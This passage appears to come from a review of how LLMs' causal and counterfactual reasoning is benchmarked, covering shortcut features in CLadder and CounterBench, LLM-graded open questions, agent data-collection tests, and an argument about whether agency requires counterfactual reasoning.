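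Newer models score very high on CLadder, a widely used 2023 test whose software generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used that software to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of them correctly when it could reason first. It scored 99.6% on questions about the average effects of actions and 94.0% on one type of counterfactual, which might suggest that it has mastered both.

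Clarke and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that models' scores on CLadder show causal reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on superficial features, such as whether the first probability in the question is larger than the second, and it reached 86.8% accuracy. They also removed the description of the causal structure, without which the questions have no definite answer, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they removed all the probabilities from the questions, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They think the models most likely learned patterns in how the questions were generated from copies of CLadder in their training data.

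On CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactuals, every commercial model tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The simple classifier, which certainly can't reason about counterfactuals, scored 79.1%, so CounterBench has superficial patterns of its own. The models' low scores therefore don't show that they can't reason about counterfactuals at all. The safest lesson is for designers to delete essential information from a test and check that scores fall sharply.

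Other tests use questions with no single right answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 graded the answers. Half the score was for whether the text clearly expressed each causal link, and half was for whether the answer covered the important mechanisms and stayed consistent with the supposition. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1%, and the lowest score was 52.0%. One weakness is that the grader and the top-scoring model come from the same company. More importantly, the first half of the score measures whether an explanation is coherent, and a false explanation can be as coherent as a true one.

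*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a consistency check for counterfactual reasoning that needs no answer key, so it can be used when the correct answers are unknown. It has a similar limit, though, because the two drug models are each internally consistent but disagree about every patient.

A good test should also let a model answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) uses 454 short scenarios written by experts and lets models label a counterfactual claim valid, invalid or conditional, where "conditional" means that the scenario leaves the answer open. On one measure of safety for counterfactual claims, GPT-5.2 scored 20% and the much older GPT-4 Turbo scored 75%, so a newer model isn't always more cautious when the evidence is insufficient.

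The rankings can reverse again in tests where agents act. Besides their repair tasks, Chen and colleagues gave 17 models questions that specified the causal comparison or decision, and let the models collect data to answer them. With an agent design that separates planning from analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 90% and GPT-6 Astra 41%. But GPT-6 Astra did best on the repair tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never succeeded.

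Some of these differences have little to do with causal reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's score on the questions rose to 77% with a simpler design that could run code. On the repair tasks, agents normally saw only their own notes and the latest result. Letting GPT-6 Astra see the whole conversation raised its success rate from 41% to 56%. Models also don't always benefit from being able to intervene. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked from raw data in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), it did worse with interventions than without them at two of the six levels, scoring 31.9% instead of 40.1% at one of them.

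### Whether an agent has to reason counterfactually

If many systems do badly on counterfactuals, they may not be agents at all. Moruzzi argues in *Climbing the Ladder* that we should attribute agency to a system only if it can reason counterfactually, and that this requires a stable model of its environment made of parts it can recombine. Her example is Bob, who wants to lose weight. He notices that playing basketball is correlated with weight loss, joins a team to check, and then infers, without trying it, that cycling would help too.

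Working out that cycling would help is valuable, but it is a prediction about an untested option. Bob doesn't have to infer anything about a past case and then imagine it changed, so the example supports requiring agents to understand interventions and generalise from them. Bob also asks whether he would have gained weight if he had eaten less on holiday in Italy. That question is counterfactual, but he could learn to eat less on his next holiday without asking it.

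Some systems, such as Dreamer 4 and the evolved monster hunters, also act well without comparing options. Moruzzi could reply that such systems cope only with familiar conditions. The theorems about world models give this reply some support, but they don't show that an agent reasons with its model. Experiments also suggest that an agent can succeed at a task without understanding its surroundings. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tests agents' knowledge of their surroundings separately from their task performance, and finds that they struggle with questions about hidden properties they could have discovered only by exploring.

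Moruzzi has a better argument when she connects counterfactuals with responsibility and explanation. If a robot breaks a parcel on the ramp, its operators may want it to work out what it should have done differently. A policy that only turns camera images into movements can't do this, however reliably it delivers parcels. The operators could add a second program with a simulator and a log of the conditions at the time, and test it with paired questions like those of Vashishtha and colleagues. The combined system could then explain the accident, although the original policy would still have chosen the ramp without using the second program.
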